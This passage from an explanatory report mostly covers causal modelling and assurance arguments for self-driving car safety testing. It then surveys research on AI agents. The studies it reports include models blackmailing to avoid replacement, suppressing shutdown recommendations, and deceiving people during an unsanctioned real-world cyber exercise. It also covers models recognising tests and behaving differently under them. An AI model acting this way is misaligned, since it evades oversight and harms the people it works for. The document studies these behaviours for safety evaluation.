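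The graphs may be unreliable. The learning method assumes linear effects and continuous noise, but every variable in the graph is either 0 or 1. A drive probably contains one collision at most, so the arrows pointing to the collision may rest on a single event. The method also compares the traffic and the car's actions at the same instant, although a car needs time to react.

The accident network's builders used similar checks and seem to have misread one. They write that the p-values were close to zero and take this as a sign of high confidence, but their table gives 0.421 and 0.231. In these tests a low p-value signals a problem, as Tang and colleagues correctly explain, so the values in the table are more reassuring than the near-zero values described in the text. Even so, a wrong graph can produce a stable estimate. Accident records also contain no safe journeys, which makes them a poor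 basis for deciding what causes accidents.

In the Naples study, CART learned the same graph from 150 starting tests as from 100, and the researchers concluded that 100 were enough to approximate the true graph. The match shows that the algorithm is consistent, but both graphs could contain the same errors. One learned graph has an arrow from road type to target speed, two inputs that the tester sets. Unless the simulator links them, that arrow probably reflects chance or the way the search selected its tests.

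A direct check would have been easy, since all of this took place in simulation. A tester can remove a vehicle that the graph identifies as a cause of a collision, rerun the scene and see whether the collision disappears. Removing a vehicle that the graph does not identify as a cause should leave the collision in place. None of the four papers reports doing this. According to Ma and Eisty, other studies that apply causal methods to software also often leave their assumptions untested.

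None of the papers reports reproducing a failure on a test track or in a second simulator. Giamattei and colleagues inspected their scenarios by hand and found none that were physically impossible, but this doesn't test whether the simulated car behaves like a real one. In Sorokin and colleagues' study, only about half the failures found in a single simulator recurred in others. If the same held for Causal-Fuzzer, about 50 of its 98 violations would recur, and nobody knows whether the same share of the competing tools' violations would.

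### Figures that look comparable

Similar results from different papers can mean different things. CounterScene produced collisions in an average of 22.7% of its longest scenes, which lasted eight to ten seconds. Zeng and colleagues' generator, which has no causal graph, succeeded in 22% of attempts. Zeng and colleagues counted valid dangerous situations as successes, while CounterScene's figure includes all collisions, even those a car could not have avoided.

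The adaptive stress test of a commercial truck, which also used no causal graph, reached a collision rate of 94.6%, about four times CounterScene's. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the stress test searched a single situation, while CounterScene had to find a different collision in each of 100 recordings.

The collision rate also depends on the number of attempts. Jing and colleagues generated 16 versions of each scene and kept the most dangerous. If a collision were equally likely in every scene, a 26% rate from the best of 16 attempts would correspond to only about 2% for a single attempt. They gave every competing tool the same 16 attempts, so the comparison within their paper is fair, but the 26% can't be compared with a figure from a tool that had only one attempt.

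The Naples and Causal-Fuzzer results aren't comparable either. Both studies counted violations over a fixed number of hours, but they used different driving software, simulators and requirements. A two-hour CART run had time for only about 11 tests, and one test could count as several violations if it broke several requirements. Comparisons mean much only between tools in the same study with the same software, time and counting rules.

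### Reading a claim of "more failures found"

A buyer or regulator who sees such a claim should first find out whether it refers to failing tests or separate problems. A developer learns more from three failures with different causes than from a hundred versions of the same failure.

Who caused the collisions also matters. In one of the Causal-Fuzzer paper's examples, a vehicle behind the car runs into it as it accelerates, and the results don't separate such cases from collisions that Apollo caused. CounterScene's examples include a vehicle that speeds up and hits the car from behind. There may be little the car could have done to avoid such collisions. Developers can learn from them, but a regulator shouldn't hold them against the car without evidence that a reasonable driver would have avoided them.

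The time budget should include building the model and running any starting tests. Including these steps reduces CART's advantage over random testing from 160% to less than 20% for a first-time user, by the estimate above. A company that tests new versions of its software every week might reasonably ignore the setup time if the old model still fits the new software.

If a supplier credits the causal model for a tool's results, the buyer can ask for the results with that model replaced by a non-causal one. Many buyers won't care which part of the tool finds the failures, but it matters to those who also plan to rely on the causal graph's explanations, for example to decide which component to repair. Those buyers should choose a few reported causes, remove each one in the simulator, and see whether the failure goes away.

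The number of violations found reflects the search method more than the safety of the car. Causal-Fuzzer found more than twice as many violations as DoppelTest in the same version of Apollo, so a company that tests with a better tool will appear to have a less safe car. Regulators who rank companies by the number of failures they report would reward weak testing. Running the same search with the same budget on a car before and after a repair is more informative, but the search should not be limited to the conditions of the original failure.

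## Opening the model and its results to outside challenge

A causal model gives outside critics more to dispute than a company's report of a million kilometres without a collision, because they can challenge the model's assumptions one at a time and calculate what follows. With only the mileage report, they can ask whether the count is complete and whether the roads were typical. But someone who suspects a particular weakness, such as poor braking on worn roads, can't point to anything in the total that would change if they were right.

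In the running example, the developer limited the car to 40 km/h in rain at night and claims that it now stops in time in all eight combinations of rain, night and polish. Someone with a copy of the model could dispute an arrow, an equation, a probability, a range or the requirement itself:

| Disputed part | Objection | Result if the objection is right |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | Dew makes dry roads as slippery as wet ones at night | The smallest margin on a dry night falls from +24.0 to +5.2 m |
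| Equation | In the wet, the brakes take 0.8 seconds to engage, not 0.5 | The smallest margin falls from +3.5 to +0.2 m |
| Probability | 9% of encounters happen on polished roads, not 5% | The original design fails in 0.33% of encounters, not 0.19% |
| Range | Wet leaves reduce friction to 0.2, below the assumed minimum of 0.3 | The repaired car is 7 m short on a rainy night |
| Requirement | Pedestrians also step out 35 m ahead, not just 70 m | The repaired car is 4.8 m short on a rainy day on polished asphalt |

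The objections about dew and brakes leave the car with a positive margin, though the one about brakes only barely does. The objections about leaves and closer pedestrians would each produce a failure. Both sides can see this before anyone runs a test, so they can concentrate on the disagreements that would change the result.

### An objection about dark clothing

Suppose a street-lighting engineer reviews the model and notices that the dummy in the developer's track tests wore a light jacket. She says that in rain at night the car detects pedestrians in dark clothing at 25 metres, not 30. The model has no arrow from clothing to detection distance. If she is right, these are the margins on a rainy night:

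| Speed | Road surface | Light clothing (m) | Dark clothing (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | ordinary | +3.4 | **−1.6** |
| 50 km/h | polished | **−9.8** | **−14.8** |
| 40 km/h | ordinary | +11.9 | +6.9 |
| 40 km/h | polished | +3.5 | **−1.5** |

The repaired car now fails on polished asphalt, where it would hit the pedestrian at about 11 km/h. The original 50 km/h design also fails on ordinary asphalt, which is much more common.

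Suppose 40% of pedestrians wear dark clothing, whatever the season or weather. On a rainy night, the original design passes only if the road is ordinary and the clothing is light, so its probability of failure per encounter is

$$0.0372 \times (1 - 0.95 \times 0.60) = 0.0160$$

where 0.0372 is the probability of rain and night together. This is 8.6 times the first estimate of 0.00186. The repaired car fails only when the road is polished and the clothing is dark, which happens on rainy nights in about one in 1,340 encounters. The repair is therefore more valuable than the developer thought, because it makes failures more than 20 times rarer. But the claim that the car always stops in time is false.

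If the developer objected that 40% is too high and lowered it to 10%, the original design would still fail nearly three times as often as first estimated. The repaired car would also still violate the requirement, because one failure in an allowed case is enough. The reviewer could also argue that people wear more dark coats in winter. If 55% wear dark clothing in winter and 35% the rest of the year, the average is still 40%, but the original design's failure probability rises to 0.0192 because most rainy nights are in winter.

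The main disagreement is about the 25-metre detection distance. At 40 km/h on wet, polished asphalt, the car needs 26.5 metres to stop, so the repair would work if the car detects a dummy in dark clothing at 28 metres. One night on a test track might be enough to check this. Driving on public roads would take much longer, because even if the reviewer is right, the repaired fleet has a 48% chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without a collision. It would take about 4,000 collision-free encounters to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence.

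If the track test confirms her figure, the developer could lower the limit to 35 km/h, which would leave a margin of 4.1 metres. The engineers should also test dark clothing in other conditions. If dark clothing also reduces the margin by 5 metres on rainy days, the margin on polished asphalt falls from 5.2 metres to 0.2.

### Defeaters in an assurance argument

Developers usually present their evidence in an *assurance argument*, also called a safety case. This is a structured case that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with its evidence and assumptions laid out for review. A *defeater* is a stated reason to doubt some part of it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, and the objection about clothing can take any of these forms:

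- A *rebutting* defeater gives a reason to think a claim is false. Here, it could be a track test in which the car hits a dummy in dark clothing.
- An *undermining* defeater questions the evidence. The detection distances may be unreliable because every dummy wore a light jacket.
- An *undercutting* defeater questions the reasoning. Passing all eight combinations doesn't establish that the car always stops in time, because clothing isn't one of the conditions.

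The developer can answer the undermining defeater by repeating the measurements with dummies in different clothes. If the reviewer has recorded a collision, the developer has to either show that the test was invalid or change the car.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common way to draw assurance arguments. It puts claims, reasoning steps and evidence in boxes and connects them with arrows. The 2021 version of the SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, added a "dialectic extension" for drawing objections in the same diagram. A challenge can target any box or arrow, including another challenge. If it succeeds, the target gets a cross. (The standard uses "rebut" and "undercut" a little differently from the definitions above, and admits that its own two uses of the terms conflict.)

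SCSC warns against attacking valid evidence when the problem is the conclusion drawn from it. The reviewer could easily make this mistake with the clothing objection. The car did detect the dummy at 30 metres, so if she disputed the measurement, the developer could show that it was accurate and appear to have answered her. Her challenge belongs on the arrow between that measurement and the claim about pedestrians in general.

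The standard leaves open who has to prove what. In its worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as somebody enters it, and the target recovers only if a counter-challenge succeeds. The standard also allows a process in which a challenge merely raises a doubt for someone to resolve. For a car already on the road, it seems safer to treat a well-supported challenge as correct until the developer answers it. For example, the developer could lower the speed limit while it arranges the track test.

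Someone also has to work out how much of the argument a successful challenge undermines. SCSC leaves this to expert judgement, since a claim with several supporting arguments may still hold if one of them fails. A causal model can replace some of that judgement with calculation. If the detection distance on rainy nights is wrong, the model shows which margins change. The developer's claim covers every allowed condition, so a single negative margin makes it false.

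*Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further by making a systematic search for defeaters part of building the argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives confirmation bias as one reason for this search, because people who judge an argument that contains only supporting evidence may find what they expect. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case built this way is incomplete until its authors have dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

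Accepting a residual doubt can be reasonable. A developer might argue that one low-speed collision in 1,340 encounters is tolerable while it improves the sensors. That would be a decision about acceptable risk, and the people exposed to it might disagree. It should be clear from the assurance argument who made the decision and on what grounds.

Waymo has published much of its approach to safety cases. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explain that the company writes its claims in plain-language tables. It assesses the argument from the top down and the evidence from the bottom up, then checks whether the implementation is credible. They acknowledge the concern that safety cases tend to include only favourable information, and they invite feedback. However, they call the work "a methods paper, not a results paper", so outsiders can use it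 to criticize Waymo's reasoning but not to recalculate a safety margin.

### Putting a number on doubtful test data

Some doubts are too vague to add to the causal model as arrows. For example, a reviewer may suspect that a test set is unrepresentative without knowing which pedestrians are missing. Burton and Herd have tried to quantify this kind of doubt for *recall*, the share of objects present that a detector finds. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use a similar method to evaluate whether a machine-learning function meets its safety requirements.

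Both methods use *subjective logic*, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, calculate these from $r$ successes and $s$ failures:

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The three numbers add up to 1, and uncertainty shrinks as the number of tests grows. The method normally adds half the uncertainty to the belief to get a single estimate of the recall.

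Suppose a detector finds 1,990 of 2,000 test pedestrians, and auditors judge 197 of 200 sampled images to be correctly labelled and typical of the ODD. (These numbers are invented.) The belief that the test data are trustworthy is 197/202, or about 0.975. The method multiplies the belief and disbelief about the detector by 0.975 and turns the rest into uncertainty. The estimate of recall falls from 99.5% to 98.2%:

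$$0.975 \times 0.9945 + 0.025 \times 0.5 \approx 0.982$$

The lower bound, which the recall has a 95% chance of exceeding, falls much further. The adjustment reduces it from 99.2% to about 95%, because the doubts reduce the evidence to the equivalent of about 76 test pedestrians. If the target were 98%, the adjusted estimate would still meet it but the lower bound would not.

In experiments with traffic signs, Herd and Burton found that single figures for common measures tended to overestimate performance, which is a good reason for developers to publish a range. However, the adjustment is only as reliable as the audit. If the auditors checked the labels but not the clothing, a test set with no dark coats could receive almost full trust. Engineers wouldn't learn from even a thorough audit that the problem was dark clothing in rain at night. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance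 of machine-learning* (2023) cautions that methods for calculating confidence in a whole argument depend on uncertain and subjective inputs.

A simpler score is the fraction of known defeaters the developer has eliminated. Herd and Burton point out that eliminating three out of five doesn't mean the claim is 60% likely to be true. A developer can also inflate the score from 3/5 to 18/20 by adding 15 trivial defeaters and dismissing them all, without making the car any safer.

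### What to publish and how to answer objections

The street-lighting engineer could make her objection precise because she knew what the model assumed and how the developer had tested it. To make such objections possible, a developer would need to publish at least:

- the graph, with a definition of each variable and the reason for each missing arrow that matters
- the equations, preferably as a file that outsiders can run with their own numbers
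- the source of each number, including how and when someone collected the data
- the requirement as a formula, the ODD and the assumed range of each condition
- the searches, including their methods, budgets and ranges, and those that found nothing
- the failures found, what the developer did about each one, and the objections that remain open

A list of failures is hard to interpret without a record of the searches that produced it. If a developer reports no failures on rainy nights, outsiders need to know whether it ran ten tests in those conditions or 10,000. They also need to know which conditions stayed fixed, since a search in which every pedestrian wore a light jacket could not have found the dark-clothing failure.

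Anyone should be able to submit an objection. Road maintenance crews know which surfaces become slippery, and cyclists know where drivers fail to see them. To keep the work manageable, the developer can require each objection to name the part of the model in dispute, give a reason and specify the conditions. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, found that several published defeaters were too general to be useful and amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for recording defeaters, which they turned into a standard card. A card for the clothing objection might look like this:

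| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | In rain at night, the car detects pedestrians in dark clothing at 25 m, not 30 m |
| Why | All test dummies wore light jackets. If the objection is right, the repaired car is 1.5 m short on polished asphalt |
| Who | Outside reviewer with experience in street lighting |
| When | On rainy nights, mostly in winter |
| Where | Pedestrian detection |
| How | Track test with a dummy in dark clothing. Until then, a limit of 35 km/h in rain at night |
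| Status | Open |

The card records the reviewer's professional background but need not include her name. It should also include any risk that remains after a repair and the event that would reopen the question.

One card from Gohar and colleagues lists a problem and its proposed repair together, which lets a reviewer see that they don't fully match. The card describes a drone whose sensors can disagree when there is radar clutter or an obstacle is partly hidden, so the drone switches between avoiding the obstacle and ignoring it. The proposed repair stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This should help with glare, which the card also lists as a trigger, but it's hard to see how it would help with radar clutter.

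The developer should answer every objection in writing, either by changing the car or the model, by refuting the objection with evidence, or by accepting it as a residual doubt and explaining how it will monitor the risk. Someone other than the model's builders should decide whether the answer is good enough. Whoever raised the objection should be able to reply, and rejected objections should stay on record because later evidence may support them.

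If many objections arrive at once, the model can help decide which to answer first. The clothing objection would multiply the original design's failure rate by 8.6, and the polished-road objection by 1.8. An objection that would produce a severe failure in the current car should take priority over both.

How much testing the developer has to repeat depends on what changes:

- If only a probability changes, the developer can usually reweight the old runs.
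- If a requirement changes, it may be enough to rescore old recordings. But a pedestrian who steps out closer to the car calls for new runs.
- If an equation or a range changes, the engineers recalculate every margin that depends on it and retest the cases closest to failure.
- If someone adds an arrow or a variable, the engineers derive the test conditions again and repeat the search. Old runs are of little help if nobody recorded the new variable.
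- If the car's software changes, measurements of the affected component are out of date until new tests reproduce them.

To answer the clothing objection, the developer has to repeat the detection tests and the search, but can keep its friction measurements. Without the model, the developer would find it harder to justify repeating only part of the work.

There is little evidence yet that such a procedure makes systems safer. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards in two case studies, one on drones and one on molecular devices, and left user studies for later. A useful experiment would give several outside teams the same model, but give only some of them its equations and search records, and compare how many real faults each group finds.

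### What developers disclose now

Current practice falls well short of this procedure. Waymo has disclosed more since its 2023 paper, announcing that it was publishing the twelve acceptance criteria it uses to decide whether its driving system is ready for the road, along with the governance structure behind those decisions (Waymo, 2025). It says no other automated vehicle company had shared this much detail about its safety processes. The accompanying paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025), treats the readiness decision as an assessment of the risk that remains before a new deployment. Outsiders can now argue that a criterion is missing, but to test whether the cars meet the existing ones they would need data that the criteria alone don't supply.

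Regulation may not guarantee outsiders' access to the model either. In 2021, Waymo proposed to the US Department of Transportation that regulation begin with manufacturers certifying their own detailed safety cases. Self-certification could still lead to a better safety argument, but it doesn't by itself give outsiders the right to see the model or get an answer to their objections.

Outside reviewers of general AI systems face similar limits. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When developers share private information with assessors, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The paper proposes audits with deep, secure access to private information and continued evaluation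 after deployment, but describes standards for working with outside assessors as still at an early stage.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a full safety case for a coding agent, along with its defeaters, the objections that could undermine its claims. The safety case is a work in progress, written to try out the paper's method. It is meant to show only that a case for deployment could be made if the planned controls and evidence turn out as hoped. Still, it shows that publishing objections alongside claims is practical.

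### Secrecy, misuse and paid reviewers

Developers will object that publishing a full model reveals trade secrets, but much of it, such as the physics of braking and the frequency of rain, isn't secret. Detection performance is more sensitive. A developer can still publish the car's detection distance under each condition without publishing the neural network, and a competitor could probably measure those distances with its own car. Under a confidentiality agreement, an independent auditor can inspect anything that has to stay private and publish the questions asked, the answers and any refusals. This is worse than open publication, because an auditor with no experience of street lighting might not think to ask about jackets.

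Published failures could also help someone cause a crash. The risk is small for a failure that requires rain, darkness and worn asphalt, because an attacker can't easily arrange those conditions. It is much greater for a jacket pattern that prevents the car from detecting the wearer. Developers could tell regulators about such a failure at once, publish its severity and the conditions in general terms, and withhold the exact pattern until they have repaired the cars. There should be a deadline for publishing the rest, or a developer could cite the risk of misuse to hide a failure indefinitely.

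Reviewers who depend on the developer for their next contract have a reason to hold back serious objections. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which someone selects or omits defeaters to make an argument look stronger than it is, and they admit that their cards don't prevent it. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the reviewers and paying them from a fee charged to all developers. The reviewers should also be free to publish all their objections.

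Having two teams review the model independently allows an estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws that the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. This estimate will be too low if both teams tend to notice the same flaws, as they would if both consisted entirely of perception engineers.

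The hardest practical problem is that a real model may be too large for anyone to read. The modular models described earlier help, because a lighting expert can review pedestrian detection without learning about the brakes. Reviewers can also start with a requirement and read only the variables that have a path to it. But a driving system that goes directly from camera images to steering may have no separate detection distance to inspect. Testers can still measure when it starts to brake, but poor vision or a bad decision could cause a late response.

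Language models could review more of a large causal model than a person has time to read. *CoDefeater* (2024) used two case studies to investigate whether language models can help analysts find defeaters. A language model might flag, for example, that none of thousands of tests varied the pedestrian's clothing. Language models could also produce more plausible objections than anyone has time to answer, so each objection should meet the same requirements as one from a person. Developers could run the published equations with the changes each objection proposes, then send an engineer the objections that produce a negative margin first.

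## Testing AI agents that act through software

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it read email, run code or change files, usually over many steps. Engineers can write requirements for an agent and search for counterexamples, as they do for a car. But they can calculate a car's safety margin from its speed, detection distance and road friction, and nobody has a comparable equation for a language model's actions.

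Take an office agent that must never send customer records outside the company. A record can leave only if the agent tries to send it, has permission to read it and can reach an outside address, and if the filter on outgoing messages misses it. When the agent has the permission and the connection,

$$P(\text{leak}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{filter misses it} \mid \text{attempt})$$

and otherwise the probability is zero. Engineers built everything that happens after the attempt, so they can inspect it. The attempt itself comes from a neural network.

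| Condition | What a tester can set or measure | How it affects a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The exact list of files and tools | Known: without permission, that route is closed |
| Network access | The exact list of reachable addresses | Known, in the same way |
| Safeguards | On or off, and the share of forbidden messages the filter blocks | Partly known, because the filter may be a neural network too |
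| Length of task | Steps or hours | Partly known: more steps give more chances |
| Conflict between instructions and goals | The wording of the instructions | Unknown |
| Belief that it is being tested | Only indirect signs | Unknown |

If an agent had the same 0.1% chance of attempting a forbidden action at every step, it would make at least one attempt in 39% of 500-step tasks. The chance probably varies, though, because an agent that is stuck may be much more likely to try something forbidden than one making steady progress. This estimate could therefore be far too high or too low.

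Permissions can also affect whether an agent attempts an action, because the agent sees which tools it has. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, a 2026 study of agents, varies how the environment responds to forbidden actions. At the strictest setting, the environment refuses to carry them out, so fewer would be completed even if the agent tried just as often. Measuring whether the agent stops trying is therefore more informative than counting completed actions.

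### Varying the conditions around an agent

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed language models in fictional companies and gave them a chance to act against their employer. Some models resorted to blackmail when the company planned to replace them. The researchers also varied the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, and found that both made harmful behaviour more common.

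*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) notes that Lynch and colleagues had adjusted their scenarios to bring out such behaviour. This is fine for showing that the behaviour can happen, but it can distort a comparison between conditions. Suppose a tester tries 50 wordings of a scenario that includes a threat, with 20 runs each, and the agent misbehaves 5% of the time whatever the wording. The worst wording will almost certainly show a rate of 15% or more by chance. If the tester then removes the threat from that wording and runs it again, the rate will probably drop back towards 5%, and the threat will seem to have tripled the rate.

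Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had the same difficulty. Their first scenarios typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting the AI down or failing to report a security incident. To limit the distortion from adjusting the scenarios, they tested their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions. They then varied 12 conditions independently in 11 office and security scenarios, with 23 models and 628,653 runs.

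Because the researchers randomized the conditions, a regression could estimate each effect without a causal graph. They reported effects as changes in odds. Doubling the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2% and a 33% rate to 50%.

The largest effects came from giving the agent a goal, creating a conflict with that goal, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. When a stated goal or a conflict clearly affected a model in a given scenario, it increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects. Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences, but they may have missed the cue, which was subtler than the others.

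These results show which conditions affect whether an agent attempts unsanctioned behaviour, but not how they do so. In one scenario, recent Claude models almost never disobeyed the user unless there was a goal conflict, in which case they often stopped to ask for clarification instead of sending an urgent email. That counts as unsanctioned behaviour, but it might be reasonable caution. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not manage to write an explicit model of how the agents decide. Their regression also has a term for each condition but none for pairs of conditions, so it can't show whether two conditions have an additional effect in combination.

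Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, did test a pair. Their 35 scenarios each contain a threat to the agent, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity to misbehave. They considered the 2025 scenarios contrived and removed the time pressure. Each of ten models went through every scenario 25 times, and the researchers also ran versions without the threat, without the opportunity, and without either. These are the rates of misaligned behaviour for seven of the models, in percent. The last column adds the separate effects of threat and opportunity to the rate with neither:

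| Model | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Both | Separate effects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 62.1 | 69.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7 | 14.1 | 35.1 | 54.6 | 48.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 36.3 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 18.4 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 24.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
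| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In control runs with neither condition, the models rarely misbehaved. Only four of the ten, including GPT-5.4, misbehaved more with both conditions than the separate effects would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to a true interaction like the one between rain, night and polish, misbehaving in 7.0% of runs with both conditions and under 2% with either alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, either condition alone was enough to cause misbehaviour in about a third of runs.

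Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved surprisingly often when the opportunity was missing. It may have found other opportunities, or removing the planned one may have changed something else. The judge, another language model, sometimes mistook neutral phrases for malicious ones, although it rarely did so when both conditions were absent. The 25 runs of each scenario use the same wording, so the results cover at most 35 independent situations.

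These numbers are hard to reuse because models differ. The rate with both conditions fell from 7.0% to 0.2% between two versions of Claude Sonnet, and nobody could have calculated the second figure from the first. A braking equation, by contrast, needs only a new friction value when the tyres change.

### An incident without a control group

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In some of the actions, the agents used deception without being instructed to. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

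AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. The agents had no specific instruction to avoid using the internet this way. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules.

Each of these conditions is a plausible cause, but the exercise can't show how much each contributed. Every run had internet access and no filters, so there are no runs without those conditions for comparison. The misleading task description did vary, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The runs also weren't independent, since later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. The rate of nine in 43 is therefore a poor estimate for any other exercise.

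AISI also can't say when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional test.

### When the agent recognises the test

A car behaves the same way on a test track as on a road with the same friction. A language model may recognise a test and behave differently, and the conditions under study can themselves make the test easier to recognise. An office agent that finds out its employer is about to abandon its goal, and then happens to find compromising emails, has good evidence that somebody wrote the scenario. "Belief" here just means whatever internal state makes the model respond as if it were in a test. The causal model then needs an indirect path as well as the direct arrow from conflict to attempt:

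$$\text{goal conflict} \rightarrow \text{belief that this is a test} \rightarrow \text{attempt}$$

Suppose an agent makes a forbidden attempt at these (invented) rates:

| | Believes the situation is real | Believes it is a test |
|---|---|---|
| No goal conflict | 10% | 5% |
| Goal conflict | 40% | 5% |

If the agent always believed the situation was real, the conflict would raise the rate by 30 percentage points. Now suppose it suspects a test in 30% of runs without a conflict, and the conflict doubles the odds, so that it suspects a test in 46% of runs with one. The tester would measure

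$$(0.54 \times 0.40 + 0.46 \times 0.05) - (0.70 \times 0.10 + 0.30 \times 0.05) \approx 0.15$$

which is about half the true effect. Most of the loss occurs because the agent recognises some tests anyway. If the conflict aroused no extra suspicion, the tester would still measure only 21 points.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that goal conflicts and threats at most roughly doubled the odds that Claude 4.5 models mentioned being tested. They had expected larger effects because the scenarios discussed both at length. Human oversight and the action's likelihood of success, which they had expected to matter less, had effects of similar size. The indirect path therefore seems real, but its strength is hard to guess for any particular condition.

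Evidence on the second arrow, from recognition to behaviour, is mixed. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* also found that changing such internal signals affects safety behaviour, but the effect varies by model. But when Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted or removed statements about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models, the models' answers barely changed.

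These results are compatible if a model's mention of a test is mostly a by-product of recognizing it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style during tests, then resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The style difference remained, at 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

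Counting such mentions is still the usual way to measure recognition. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's results for two versions of Claude Opus to show how misleading this can be:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

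A tester who counted only spontaneous mentions would conclude that the newer model recognised fewer tests. But asking the model whether it suspected a test may prompt a suspicion it didn't have while it was working.

Researchers have therefore looked for signs in a model's internal activity that it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found signals that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models they studied. But the signals barely predicted which prompts would make a model mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every case. That could mean the models recognise tests without saying so, or that the signals pick up something else, such as the style of benchmark questions.

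To find out which, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the methods they tried for examining the model's internals could reliably predict when it would add the symbol.

The symbol, though the best available label, worked badly in agent tests. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the symbol's rate from 5.0% to 94.3% on one set of harmful questions. On agentic misalignment scenarios, the rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.4%, even though the original model had suspected an evaluation in 13.5% of those runs.

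Discarding every run in which the agent mentions a test leaves in the runs where it recognised the test without saying so, and can also bias the comparison. Suppose careful agents are more likely to notice a test and less likely to break rules. Because a goal conflict makes the test easier to notice, discarding the runs with mentions would remove more careful behaviour from the group with the conflict than from the group without it. The remaining runs would then exaggerate the effect of the conflict.

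It's better to set the agent's belief about whether it's being tested as another test condition, by telling it that the situation is real, telling it that it's a test, or changing its internal signals. All of these can have side effects. An agent may become suspicious if somebody insists that a situation is real, and Heidari and colleagues found that strong changes to internal signals made one model return empty answers. If several imperfect interventions give similar results, the tester can have some confidence in those results.

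Deployment doesn't give a clean baseline either, because models sometimes mistake real work for a test. Before its special training, the model in Donnelly and colleagues' study suspected it was being evaluated in 9.5% of conversations taken from real users. Safety depends on how an agent behaves with the beliefs it has in deployment, which may differ from both "always real" and "always a test".

According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on an advanced model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were not reliable. That seems the right decision for claims about how the model would behave in deployment. A model that misbehaves while suspecting a test has still misbehaved, so any failures an evaluator finds remain useful.

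### Proving safety against a model of the world

Some researchers think that testing can never provide enough assurance for powerful AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers should instead produce a quantitative guarantee, from three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
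- The *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The earlier proof about the repaired car has the same components. The world model is the margin equation with its allowed ranges, the specification is a positive margin, and the verifier is the argument about the worst allowed case.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:
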